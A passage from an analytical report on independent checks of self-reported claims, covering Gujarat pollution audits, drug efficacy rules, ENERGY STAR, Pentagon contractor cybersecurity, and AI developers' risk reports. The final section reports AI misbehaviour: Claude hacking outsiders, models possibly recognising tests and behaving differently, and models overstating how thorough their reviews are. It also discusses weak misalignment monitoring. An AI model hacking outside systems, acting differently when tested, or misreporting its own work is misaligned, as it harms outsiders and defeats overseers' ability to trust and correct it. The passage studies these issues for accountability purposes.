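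Across all pollutants, about 85 percent of auditors' readings were within the limits, compared with 56 percent of repeat measurements. This gap of 29 percentage points is the equivalent of claim inflation in readiness levels.

### The new audit system

The experiment covered 473 factories around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new audit system for two years and left the other 240 under the old one.

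| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The factory | A random draw |
| Who pays | The factory | A central pool, raised for the study |
| Fee | Negotiated, about 24,000 rupees on average | Set in advance, 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Back-checks | None that auditors expected | A random 20 percent of readings |
| Pay for accuracy | None | From the second year |

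In a back-check, a second party repeats the measurements for a sample of audited cases to test the auditor. Engineering colleges again filled this role. They never audited this class of factory themselves, so they weren't competing for the work. They measured the same pollutants at the same points, typically ten days after the auditor. Auditors knew how likely a back-check was but not when one would come.

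In the second year, the researchers tied auditors' pay to how closely their readings matched the back-checks. For each pollutant, they subtracted the back-check reading from the auditor's and divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much readings for that pollutant vary. If the auditor reports 140, the college finds 200 and the standard deviation is 100, the score is −0.6. They averaged the scores within water and within air, then averaged those two results to give each auditor one score, with zero as a perfect match. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. Average pay stayed at 45,000 rupees, so rewarding accuracy did not make the system more expensive overall.

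### False reports fell by about 80 percent

Under the new system, the 29-point inflation fell by 23 points, or about 80 percent, but some false reporting remained. For particulates, 39 percent of the new auditors' readings were still just under the limit, compared with only 14 percent of back-check readings.

Random assignment makes it unlikely that the two groups of factories differed much at the start, but better auditors could still have joined the new system. Of the 34 audit firms active in the second year, 15 worked under both systems at once, so Duflo and colleagues could compare each of these firms with itself. The firms reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at factories in the new system than at factories that had hired them directly. So the auditors could always have done honest work, but many did it only when the terms of the job changed.

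Around 30 percent of factories filed no audit report in a given year, and the dirtiest may have been the least likely to file. However, the share was similar in both groups, and the estimates for false compliance barely changed when the researchers adjusted for it. They also chose which old-system factories to back-check partly to cover auditors who worked in both groups, so the 59 percent is not an exact figure for all factories in the region.

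### Factories polluted less, mostly the worst ones

Six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured pollution at factories in both groups. Factories in the new system emitted 0.21 standard deviations less on average. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, the research network that several of the economists belong to, reports this as a 28 percent reduction.

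This result is less certain than the one about reporting. It comes mainly from water pollution; the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. A few factories under the old system had extremely high readings, and when the researchers capped the top 1 percent of readings, the effect fell by almost half, to 0.11. They had reasons not to cap them, since those factories had a history of violations and their other samples were also far above average. The share of readings within the legal limits did not clearly rise either.

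The regulator's enforcement pattern explains that odd combination. When its inspectors found a factory slightly over a limit, they threatened closure or cut off the electricity or water less than 10 percent of the time. For a factory at more than ten times the limit, they did so more than 70 percent of the time. An honest report therefore put only the worst polluters at serious risk of these penalties, and they are the ones that cleaned up. If the regulator had ignored the reports, accurate audits would probably not have reduced pollution.

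Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost at $1,300 per factory and the benefit at $7,300, and call these numbers "far from definitive".

### Why nobody can say which part worked

Every factory in the new system got the whole package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed to the 80 percent. Testing each part separately would have required many more factories and might have been uninformative, because the parts support one another.

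The furniture shop's supplier can serve as an example in place of a factory. If the supplier still picks its own tester, occasional back-checks do little, because a tester known for leniency keeps getting hired. If someone else assigns the tester but the supplier negotiates the fee, the tester may skimp on the work. If the fee is generous but nobody repeats any tests, the tester can take the money and report whatever the supplier likes, perhaps for a small extra payment.

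Two findings hint at the effects of individual parts of the new system, though both are weaker evidence than the main result. When pay for accuracy began in the second year, reported pollution at factories in the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, after it had been falling. That looks like an effect of the pay, but it is a before-and-after comparison, so something else that changed for those factories at the new year could have caused the jump. Late in the experiment, auditors who had recently had a back-check at one of their old-system factories also became more accurate at others, presumably because they realised those could be back-checked too.

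The comparison within firms rules out the explanation that auditors became more honest simply because they were better off. If that were the reason, their reports would have improved at all the factories they served.

### What Gujarat adopted

The regulator approved the reform in 2012, and it took effect in 2015 after the High Court agreed. According to J-PAL, software has assigned auditors across the state since March 2015, so neither auditors nor officials can choose who audits whom. Fees are also fixed.

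*Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, which helped fund the experiment, reports that officials were still reading through the audit reports instead of sending anyone to do back-checks, which repeat the measurements. No official gave a reason, but 3ie suggests a shortage of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors. The blogger gulzar05 (2015) had already raised a similar doubt. Running the scheme across a state means selecting auditors openly, assigning them, supervising their visits, managing the back-checks and compiling the reports, and a weak administration could fail at any of these.

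The 80 percent figure therefore applies to a system that Gujarat has only partly adopted. Random assignment and fixed fees may be enough to keep most of the gain, or auditors who expect no back-check may gradually return to reporting safe-looking numbers. The experiment can't show which is more likely because it didn't test the measures separately.

Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, studied the model but changed nothing. In August 2025 India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national audit rules that require random assignment of auditors but leave fees to later guidelines. A designated agency will monitor the auditors, but its listed duties don't include repeating their measurements. An auditor's listed tasks also include audits commissioned by a project's own developer, which may conflict with random assignment. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*,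 a legal commentary published by Law and Other Things, warns that gaps in authority and transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility.

### Drug efficacy after 1962

American drug makers could once claim that a product worked without proving it, as AI developers can now. A 1938 law required them to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. They could sell the drug if the agency didn't object in time.

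In October 1962, Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which began requiring drug manufacturers to provide "substantial evidence" of effectiveness and wait for FDA approval before selling a drug. The law defined substantial evidence as adequate and well-controlled studies by qualified experts. Congress acted amid alarm over thalidomide, a sedative that had caused severe birth defects abroad. Thalidomide was a safety failure, but Senator Kefauver had been pressing for proof of effectiveness before the scandal broke.

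The law also covered drugs that the FDA had cleared since 1938. In 1966 the agency hired the National Academy of Sciences to review them, and the Academy set up 30 panels of medical experts. Manufacturers could submit evidence but did not choose or pay the panels. The Supreme Court summarised the outcome in *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning* (1973). The panels had reviewed about 16,500 claims for some 4,000 drugs, and 70 percent of the claims lacked substantial evidence. Only 434 drugs were effective for everything their makers claimed.

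Many of these drugs went on sale when controlled trials were uncommon, so some may have worked even though their claims were unsupported. The FDA gave manufacturers time to produce better evidence, and its 1984 count was less damning. Of 3,443 products, it had found 2,225 effective and 1,051 not effective, close to a third of those decided, with 167 still pending.

The panels in this review rated a fixed list of existing claims, so a change in medicine or in the market can't explain what they found, as it often could in a before-and-after comparison. The review is good evidence that manufacturers had overstated many claims, and that a regulator with the power to withdraw products could take many of those claims off the market.

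Whether the law made *new* drugs better is harder to establish. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) that it did not. The number of new chemical compounds introduced fell from about 42 a year in 1951–62 to 16 a year in 1963–70, but by his estimates the share that were ineffective did not fall. If he was right, the law kept out effective drugs as well as ineffective ones. However, introductions had begun to decline before 1962, and Peltzman had to infer quality from indirect signs such as sales and expert opinion. The dispute has never been clearly resolved, because no comparable country could serve as a control.

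Under this system, the manufacturer still runs and pays for the trials. The FDA is independent because it can set the standards for a good trial in advance, examine the data behind the manufacturer's summary, and refuse approval.

### Trial registration

Even a well-run trial can yield an inflated claim if the researchers choose afterwards which result to emphasise. A heart trial may record deaths, strokes, heart attacks, blood pressure and much else. Suppose it tracks 20 unrelated outcomes and the drug does nothing. The chance that at least one outcome passes the usual 5 percent test for significance is:

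1 − 0.95^20 = 64 percent

To prevent this, researchers register a trial by entering its main outcome in a public database before the trial starts. The US government opened the best-known database, ClinicalTrials.gov, to the public in 2000, and from 2005 leading medical journals refused to publish new unregistered trials. Registration leaves a dated record that any reader can compare with the published article, though nobody is appointed to check the trial.

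In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015), Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) reported a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published later, all of which were registered, 2 (8 percent) did.

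The drop is too large to be chance, and Kaplan and Irvin checked two other explanations. The share of trials that used a placebo had not changed, and trials with industry co-sponsors were no more likely to report success. They also noticed that 12 of the 25 later trials had found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular outcome other than their primary one. If those researchers had been free to present that outcome as their main result, the success rate might have looked about the same as before.

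The main objection is that all the registered trials are recent and all the unregistered ones are old, so other changes in cardiology could be responsible. By 2000, patients in the comparison groups were often taking statins and better blood-pressure drugs, which left less room for a new treatment to help, and researchers had already found many of the treatments with large effects. Timing is also a problem, because ALLHAT, a huge comparison of blood-pressure drugs that reported in 2002, enrolled its first patients in 1994, when there was no public registry to constrain it. Kaplan and Irvin say only that registration "may have contributed".

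Research on antidepressants measures inflation more directly, because it compares journal articles with the FDA's files on the same trials. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Erick Turner and colleagues examined 74 trials of older drugs. The FDA had judged 38 positive, and all but one of those appeared in journals. Of the other 36, 22 went unpublished, 11 were published in a form that made them look positive, and 3 were reported as unsuccessful. When Turner and another team repeated the comparison in 2022 for four newer drugs, they found that researchers had openly reported 7 of 15 unsuccessful trials, and that the published literature exaggerated the drugs' benefit about half as much as it had for the older ones. Plausible reasons include trial registration, a 2007 law that required companies to post results, and the bad publicity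 from the first study.

A record of what researchers planned to measure helps only if someone checks the published results against it. In 2015 and 2016, Ben Goldacre and colleagues at Oxford did this for 67 new trials in five leading medical journals. *COMPare* (2019) reports that 58 had discrepancies serious enough for a letter of correction, such as missing outcomes or new ones added without explanation. The journals published 23 of the 58 letters.

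### ENERGY STAR

ENERGY STAR is a US government label for efficient appliances, electronics and building products. In 2010 it covered more than 40,000 models, and the government was putting about $300 million into rebates for buyers of efficient appliances. Manufacturers mostly certified their own products by filling in a form.

For *Energy Star Program* (2010), GAO investigators tested the process undercover by setting up four fake companies with websites and rented mailboxes and submitting 20 products that did not exist. The programme certified 15, rejected 2 and had not answered on the other 3 when the investigation ended. It approved a computer monitor within 30 minutes. It also approved a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator, probably because the efficiency figures were plausible enough to pass the automated system and nobody read the description. When a dehumidifier's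 figures seemed too good, an official asked the company to confirm them, and an emailed confirmation was enough.

Only 4 of the 20 products fell into categories that required outside verification, and what happened to them is more instructive than the alarm clock:

| Product | What the officials did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilating fan | Asked the named testing body, which had never tested it | Rejected |
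| Compact fluorescent bulb | Insisted on certification from a designated laboratory | Rejected |
| Room air cleaner | Accepted the company's word in place of the laboratory's file number | Certified |
| String of decorative lights | Had not replied to test results from an invented laboratory | No decision |

Requiring a certificate evidently did nothing until an official contacted the body that was supposed to have issued it, though four products are a small sample to generalise from. One of the four was an air cleaner, which the company's website pictured as a space heater with a feather duster attached.

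The test proved that a fraudulent company could get the label. It did not measure how often real manufacturers overstated their products' efficiency, and GAO did not examine the checks made after products went on sale. Some of those checks worked. After rivals complained, the Energy Department ordered LG to remove the label from some of its refrigerators.

Since January 1, 2011, every product has needed outside certification to carry the Energy Star label. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which runs the scheme, had announced the change in December 2009, so the undercover test supported the reform but did not start it. Manufacturers choose and pay one of more than 20 certification bodies, much as factories in Gujarat once chose their auditors. They may run the first test in their own laboratory under supervision, according to Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Third-party verification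 required for Energy Star products*.

Manufacturers have less influence over the second test. The certification bodies use an outside laboratory to retest a sample of products already on sale. According to Energy Star, the EPA can nominate up to half of the sample, and the rest is chosen at random. A manufacturer can dispute a failure, but if the failure becomes final, the product loses the label and goes on a public list.

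If outside certification had reduced overstatement, one might expect fewer products to fail once they were on sale. The published figures go the other way:

| Period | Certification | Models tested | Failed or disqualified | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2007 | Mostly by the manufacturer | 172 | 3 | 1.7% |
| 2014 | By an outside body | 2,070 | 58 | 2.8% |
| 2023 | By an outside body | 1,218 | 74 | 6.1% |

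The first row comes from EPA's *Integrity Report 2007*, the second from Energy Star's *CB Compliance Webinar* (2015) and the third from Energy Star's *Verification Testing Rates* (2024) and the programme's website.

These figures don't show that manufacturers became less honest. The early tests covered only 10 kinds of product, and with 3 failures in 172, the true failure rate could have been as high as 5 percent. Requirements have also tightened since then, and if the EPA nominates models it has doubts about, the sample will fail more often than the overall market. But the figures don't support the claim that certification reduced overstatement either, and there is no reliable earlier figure to compare with the 94 percent compliance rate the programme now advertises.

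Light bulbs are a partial exception. Compact fluorescent bulbs failed so often that the EPA began requiring extra tests of them in 2013. When one bulb failed, companies had to consider other bulbs from the same factory, which often supplied several brands, and document better quality control. Energy Star reports that disqualifications then "decreased meaningfully". Energy Star was assessing its own programme, and shops were moving to LED bulbs in the same years, but the requirements did at least target the source of the failures.

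### What the successful requirements share

| Requirement | Who chose and paid the checker | Basis for judging the effect |
|---|---|---|
| New audits in Gujarat | Random draw; central pool | Randomised experiment |
| Review of drugs sold before 1962 | The FDA hired the Academy, which chose the panels | Outside re-rating of a fixed list of claims |
| Efficacy trials for new drugs | The manufacturer pays for the trials; the FDA judges them | Before and after |
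| Trial registration | Nobody; any reader can check | Before and after |
| ENERGY STAR certification | The manufacturer chooses and pays; the EPA nominates some retests | Before and after |

The two requirements with the best evidence share three features. In both Gujarat and the review of older drugs, the party making the claim could not choose the checker, negotiate the fee or dismiss the checker for an unwelcome answer. The checkers also looked beyond the claimant's own summary, inspecting factory chimneys in Gujarat and clinical evidence in the drug review. Finally, a regulator was ready to cut off a factory's power or take a drug off sale.

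Having someone other than the claimant pay for an evaluation is probably less important than keeping the claimant from controlling it. Drug makers pay for their own trials, but the FDA can still refuse a weak one because it sets the standard and sees the data. In the Gujarat experiment, central payment was always combined with random assignment and back-checks, so the results don't show whether central payment works alone.

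Every row includes a standard fixed in advance, but those standards also existed before the reforms. Gujarat had clear pollution limits while auditors were recording false readings, and ENERGY STAR had written specifications when it certified the alarm clock. Clear definitions matter more where people honestly disagree about what a level means. That may have been the case in epidemic preparedness, where the gap between states' own scores and outside scores narrowed as WHO revised its questionnaires, although this evidence, too, is only a before-and-after comparison.

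## Why are independent checks weakened or withdrawn?

Gujarat's regulator adopted part of a working audit system but left out the back-checks. The US Department of Defense went further in July 2026 by suspending a programme under which outside assessors would have verified how well contractors protect military data. It kept the contractors' own scores in force.

### How contractors score themselves

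The department buys from about 200,000 companies, and many keep technical drawings and other sensitive but unclassified material on their own computers. Since 2016, companies that hold such material have had to meet 110 security requirements. A company scores itself by starting at 110 points and subtracting 1, 3 or 5 for each requirement it doesn't meet, depending on how serious the gap is. The lowest possible score is −203.

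The department's inspector general reported in 2019 that contractors did not meet the requirements consistently, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026). Congress then ordered a better framework, and in 2020 the department set up the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). In its current form it has three levels:

| Level | Information the company handles | Requirements | Who assesses |
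|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic contract information | 15 | The company, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | The company or, for defence-related information, an accredited outside firm, every three years |
| 3 | The most critical unclassified information | 134 | Government assessors, every three years |

The requirements at level 2 were already in force, so CMMC's main addition there was the outside firm.

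Contractors objected to the first version's complexity and cost, especially the cost of outside assessments. In November 2021 the department suspended its pilot projects, according to a later Federal Register notice, and began work on a simpler version. That version became a final rule in October 2024. Its first phase, which relies mainly on self-assessment, started on November 10, 2025. The second phase, which requires outside certification at level 2, was due a year later. Even on that schedule, outside certification would have become a general requirement seven years after the inspector general's report.

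### MORSE Corp's two scores

MORSECORP Inc. (MORSE), a Massachusetts company that worked for the Army and the Air Force, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 a cybersecurity consultant told the company that its score was actually −142. MORSE corrected the official record eleven months later, in June 2023, three months after the government had served it with a subpoena. According to the Department of Justice's 2025 settlement announcement, *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*, MORSE admitted these facts and accepted responsibility.

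The scoring rules show how different the two numbers are. A company with 104 points has lost 6, so it has at most six unmet requirements. A company with −142 has lost 252, and since no requirement costs more than 5 points, at least 51 of the 110 must be unmet. The claim inflation is:

104 − (−142) = 246 points, on a scale that spans 313

The two scores are eighteen months apart, so changes to MORSE's systems could explain some of the difference. The company admitted that it had not fully met the requirements at either date, but it did not admit how far short it fell in January 2021. It also admitted that it had no consolidated written security plan for each of its systems until that month, so it is hard to imagine that the score of 104 came from a careful assessment.

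An outside opinion existed for most of the last year in which the false score stood, but the department's records did not change because MORSE controlled the entry. Under CMMC, the outside firm would have decided whether to grant the certificate, so MORSE could have refused an assessment or disputed the result but could not have certified itself at 104.

The MORSE case came to light because someone sued. Secureframe's *CMMC News 2026* (2026), a log kept by a compliance vendor, describes a second case, from June 2026. Government assessors gave LOGZONE, an Alabama company with two Navy contracts, −170 points, a lower score than MORSE's, and the company paid $507,144 to settle allegations of false claims. Neither case shows how reliable a typical contractor's score is.

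Jacob Hill, a director at the compliance company Summit 7, says in GovCIO Media's *Where the Pentagon’s CMMC Overhaul Could Go Next* that government assessors often tell contractors they are 100 or 150 points below the score they reported. That would be a third to a half of the whole scale. This is a rough estimate, because Hill's employer sells help with CMMC and the government may choose to inspect companies it already doubts. The department has the data for a better one, since it could compare its assessors' scores with the contractors' own.

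### Too few assessors

By December 2025, 92 firms had authorisation to certify contractors, and 633 people had qualified as assessors. According to Secureframe, 1,074 level 2 certificates had been issued by the end of March 2026.

The department had not published a plan for closing the gap, which could be large. If a quarter of the 200,000 contractors needed an outside certificate every three years, the 92 firms would have to complete about 16,700 assessments a year. That is 181 per firm, or one every two days. The quarter is an assumption, but even a tenth would require about 72 assessments per firm each year. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) reports that experts said thousands of assessment firms or assessors would be needed to cut waiting times and fees.

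In March 2026, GAO warned that the department depended on private firms to supply enough assessors and had not planned for a shortage. Officials told GAO that they had not documented such risks because they were outside the department's control. They also pointed to waivers, which senior acquisition officials could grant. GAO answered that waivers would not fix the shortage, and that frequent waivers could defeat the programme's purpose of verifying what companies do. The department agreed to assess the risks, but four months later it suspended the requirement altogether.

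One shortage of assessors can lead to another. A firm has to train assessors and pass a government assessment of its own systems before it can certify anyone, and it will do that only if it expects customers. The department had already stopped and redesigned the programme once. After a second stop, investors have less reason to trust the next start date, so any future requirement may again begin with too few assessors.

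### The department's reasons

On July 13, 2026, the Department of War announced in *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) that the second phase would not begin in November. It gave a task force 60 days to review the whole programme. In the meantime, the department would rely on self-assessments and "select government-led assessments", and contractors would still have to protect the data.

Cost was the main argument, and officials and auditors have cited very different figures for it:

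| Figure | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $4,042 to $117,768 | One assessment, depending on the type | The department's 2021 announcement, cited by GAO |
| About $150,000 | Average level 2 compliance for one contractor | Department estimate, cited by Under Secretary Michael Duffey |
| About $388,600 | A small business that may assess itself | Small Business Administration |
| $593,800 | A small business that needs outside certification | Small Business Administration |

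The last two figures appear in MeriTalk's account of the suspension. If they describe similar companies, outside certification adds about $205,000, and a company that assesses itself still spends roughly two-thirds of the $593,800. Summit 7's *CMMC Phase 2 Suspended with 60 Day Review. What Happens Next?* quotes Duffey as saying the department was not relaxing its standards, only removing "the bureaucracy of the third-party assessment". If the standards are unchanged, that remaining spending should not fall. A company that saves much more than the cost of the assessor and the paperwork is probably doing less about security.

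Compliance is still a real burden for small firms, because a fixed cost takes a larger share of their revenue. These firms make up about three-quarters of the department's suppliers. Callye Keen, who runs the Virginia manufacturer Kform, told the visiting officials that every year the company has to choose between compliance and another machine, robot or engineer. The department says that losing suppliers, as it would if enough small firms stopped bidding, would delay equipment for the troops. Its announcement tied the suspension to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's wider effort to buy weapons faster.

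Some of the cost comes from how the department marks sensitive information. Industry groups told the task force that officials do this inconsistently, so larger contractors sometimes impose the full requirements on suppliers that will never handle such information. Clearer marking would save money without removing the outside check. Secureframe quotes one of these groups, the Professional Services Council, as asking the department "to improve execution, not to postpone or weaken the requirements".

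The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, instead criticized CMMC because an assessment shows a company's security on one day, while attackers keep changing their methods. She also said that CMMC does not cover keeping a production line running through an attack. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, reports her summary that compliance "doesn't equal security". These are good reasons to want something better than CMMC, but weak reasons to prefer self-assessment, which also measures the same 110 requirements on one day and is done by a company with an interest in the result.

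### The case for keeping the assessors

Critics of the suspension mostly point to the contractors' record. MITRE (2024), which had itself been through several government security assessments, had called in-person, independent audits "a fundamental necessity" for making contractors meet their contract requirements. Katie Arrington, a former chief information officer at the department, opposed loosening the standard in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026). Matthew Travis also called outside verification indispensable, though he heads The Cyber AB, which accredits assessment firms and would have little to do without it.

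The critics have good evidence that some self-assessments are badly wrong, but much less evidence that CMMC certification corrects them. There were about a thousand certificates, mostly held by companies that chose to get certified early, so nobody could have compared certified and uncertified contractors fairly. The department stopped the programme before anyone could find out whether it worked.

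Some large contractors had started to demand evidence themselves. L3Harris Missile Solutions told suppliers in April 2026 to prove they had the required certification by July 30, and the suspension did not forbid such demands. According to Secureframe, Lockheed Martin is less strict and excuses suppliers from a survey of their security risks if they report a level 2 assessment, even a self-assessment. A supplier with an inflated score can therefore skip the survey, even if it has serious risks to hide.

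### The review and the rising scores

The department made the suspension harder to reverse before the 60-day review ended. MeriTalk reports that on September 3, with eight days left, the department's head of contracting policy ordered officials to remove outside assessments from current solicitations and existing contracts.

By then the task force had received more than 1,100 responses, and Davies said that over half favoured the pause and some reform. The department had asked for views from the companies affected, which would bear the costs of certification directly, so this majority reflects how unpopular the programme was with them rather than whether it was worthwhile. Davies also acknowledged that the department still had to work out how to prove that contractors were following the rules. By late October the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps to deal with the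 programme's long-standing problems, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

Meanwhile, *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reported in August that self-assessed scores had reached a record high in a survey, though contractors doubted their accuracy. A compliance vendor commissioned the survey, and such companies sell more when contractors are worried. An article from the same week, *Contractors’ CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026), reported rising confidence in its headline. It covered two surveys, by the vendors Kiteworks and CyberSheath. The reports may be compatible, because a manager can feel readier than last year and still not trust the exact score. Real security improvements would also raise scores, and a survey can't separate those from generous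 self-scoring.

### The Pentagon's weapons testers

The department had cut back an independent check on its own weapons a year before it suspended CMMC. Congress created that check, the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, in 1983, when many members distrusted the results that the armed services reported for weapons they wanted to buy. The services still run the tests, in which ordinary troops use the weapon in realistic conditions. The director approves the test plans for major programmes and reports to the defence secretary and Congress on whether the testing was adequate and the weapon is effective. A major weapon cannot enter full production until that report is complete. The law also bars the manufacturer's staff from most of the testing, and a computer simulation alone does not count as an operational test.

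The director does not work for the programme, and the programme manager can't stop the director's report from reaching Congress. This makes the report a stronger check than a readiness assessment, for which the programme manager usually picks the experts.

In a May 2025 memo, Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and give up its contractor support, changes expected to save more than $300 million a year. He described some of its functions as redundant and said they got in the way of delivering weapons quickly.

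The case for speed is serious, because a weapon that arrives after 12 years may be obsolete, and troops who have to wait for it face a risk that no test report records. Congress wanted a separate test office because the services' own test agencies belong to the organisations that want the weapons, although a second set of analysts can look like duplication. An office with half the people has to examine fewer programmes or examine each one less closely. The law still requires its report, so Congress could receive the same kind of report as before, based on less work.

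### Why checks lose support

In both cases the department kept the formal standard but cut the means of checking compliance. Contractors must still meet 110 requirements, and major weapons still need a report. Officials can truthfully say they have not lowered the standard, and cutting staff or suspending a deadline attracts less opposition than weakening a rule would.

The department also needed the weapons and suppliers that the checks were delaying, unlike a drug regulator, which has no use for the drug it reviews. Pentagon leaders soon have to answer publicly for a late programme, but they may never have to answer for an undetected flaw, or may have moved on by the time it appears.

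The cost of an assessment is also easier to see than its benefit. Kform can say what an assessment costs and which machine it could have bought instead, but nobody can identify a company whose designs were saved from theft because an assessor found an open account. This imbalance helps explain why it took GAO, an auditor outside the department, to find that satellite ratings were inflated.

Opponents can fairly object to a check that is slow or expensive, and poor planning can make a check slow. The department knew it had too few assessors but did not prepare for the shortage. According to Secureframe, it then cited limited capacity as a reason for the suspension.

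### What penalties can replace

With outside certification suspended, the main threat to a contractor that overstates its score is the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money from companies that knowingly submit false claims for payment. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. The law firm McGuireWoods (2026) notes that a contractor can be liable whether or not an outside firm has assessed it. Jenner & Block, another law firm, argues in *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* that the suspension may increase the risk because the government now depends on the contractor's own statement.

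The law lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds, which gives employees who know the real score a reason to speak. The whistleblower in the MORSE case received $851,000, or 18.5 percent of the settlement. This is an advantage over scheduled inspections, because an assessor who visits once every three years may never learn what such an employee knows.

Whether the threat deters a company that cares only about money depends on the chance of being caught:

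break-even chance = cost of complying ÷ penalty

If complying costs $388,600, the Small Business Administration's figure, a firm facing a penalty the size of MORSE's $4.6 million loses money by cheating, on average, once its chance of being caught exceeds 8.4 percent. With a penalty the size of LOGZONE's $507,144, the chance would have to exceed 77 percent. The formula leaves out legal fees, lost contracts and damage to a firm's reputation, which strengthen deterrence, and delay, which weakens it. With so few cases among 200,000 contractors, a small firm could reasonably conclude that its own risk of being caught is well below 77 percent.

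Even a large penalty does little about honest mistakes, because a company that took reasonable care has probably not broken the law. Penalties also come late. MORSE's score stood for 29 months, and a settlement cannot recover designs copied in the meantime.

Leslie Beavers, a former senior information official at the department, suggested a cheaper way to catch some of these errors to GovCIO Media. Companies would sign their self-assessments, and the government would scan the internet-facing parts of their networks. Beavers thought this might provide 80 or 90 percent of the assurance. It could cover every contractor, but an outside scan wouldn't show whether a company has a security plan, which MORSE lacked, or who can open a file on an internal server.

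The government-led assessments that continue during the suspension could catch those problems at a small number of contractors. Their value depends on how the department chooses whom to visit. If it visits only contractors it already suspects, the others can guess that they won't be checked. If it chose some at random, as the researchers in Gujarat did with their back-checks, every contractor would face some risk of a visit, and the department could estimate the average gap between reported and true scores. With 200 random visits and gaps that typically vary by 80 points (an invented figure), it would know that average to within about 11 points.

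## What independent evidence stands behind AI developers' claims?

A defence contractor that scores its own security has a reason to err in one direction, but an AI developer has reasons both to overstate and to understate what its model can do. Customers pay more for a model that can work for days without help, so the developer gains by overstating the model's usefulness. Regulators may restrict a model that could do serious damage, so the developer also gains by understating the danger. Customers and regulators are often asking about the same ability, since a model that finds security flaws in a customer's software could also find them in a hospital's.

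Anthropic wrote to Congress about incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders. According to a list of complaints by the critic Nathan Calvin, discussed in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company called the incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked the letter back, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that it could have handled the matter better. He also listed safety decisions that had cost the company money, such as strict safeguards against biological misuse. So incentives don't determine what a company will claim. They can even favor warning that a model is dangerously capable, because the warning also advertises the model.

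### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out the company's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The section on misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, mainly covers Mythos 5 and a second model, called Model 2. Its argument consists of eight claims. The most important are that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm if a model misbehaved.

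Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR, the non-profit behind the time-horizon measurements, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers made only minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments.

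The METR reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They gave less weight to alignment training and safeguards, and described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The internal version of the report included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

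The two verdicts are compatible, because a catastrophe of this kind needs several things to go wrong together:

chance of catastrophe = chance the model is able × chance it is misaligned × chance the safeguards fail

Each factor assumes that the ones before it hold. If the model has a 1 percent chance of being able (an invented figure), the total risk can't exceed 1 percent, even if the other two factors are unknown. But if a later model has a 50 percent chance, the same argument shows only that the risk is at most 50 percent. Developers who rely on limited ability therefore have to reassess the risk for every stronger model. Once limited ability no longer keeps the risk low, they need good evidence about alignment or safeguards, which METR found lacking.

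Good evidence about alignment is hard to get. Anthropic's listed limitations include the possibility that its models recognise tests more often than it believes, in which case good behaviour in a test may not carry over to real use. Anthropic's report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. Such a review may catch mistakes, but it's a self-assessment by one of the developer's own models, and models often overstate how thorough their reviews are.

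METR had reached a similar mixed conclusion in May about Anthropic's February argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with Anthropic because of later evidence, including its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

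These reviews seem to have changed what Anthropic publishes. In May, METR expected the company to revise the public report. It had expected the same in March after reviewing an earlier report on sabotage (METR, 2026).

The sharpest disagreement is about a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from November, accepts that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic writes its own thresholds and updated the one for automated AI research in the August report. Part of the dispute may therefore be about where the threshold should be, just as the Navy and GAO disagreed over which submarine technologies were critical.

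### Evidence that readers can't see

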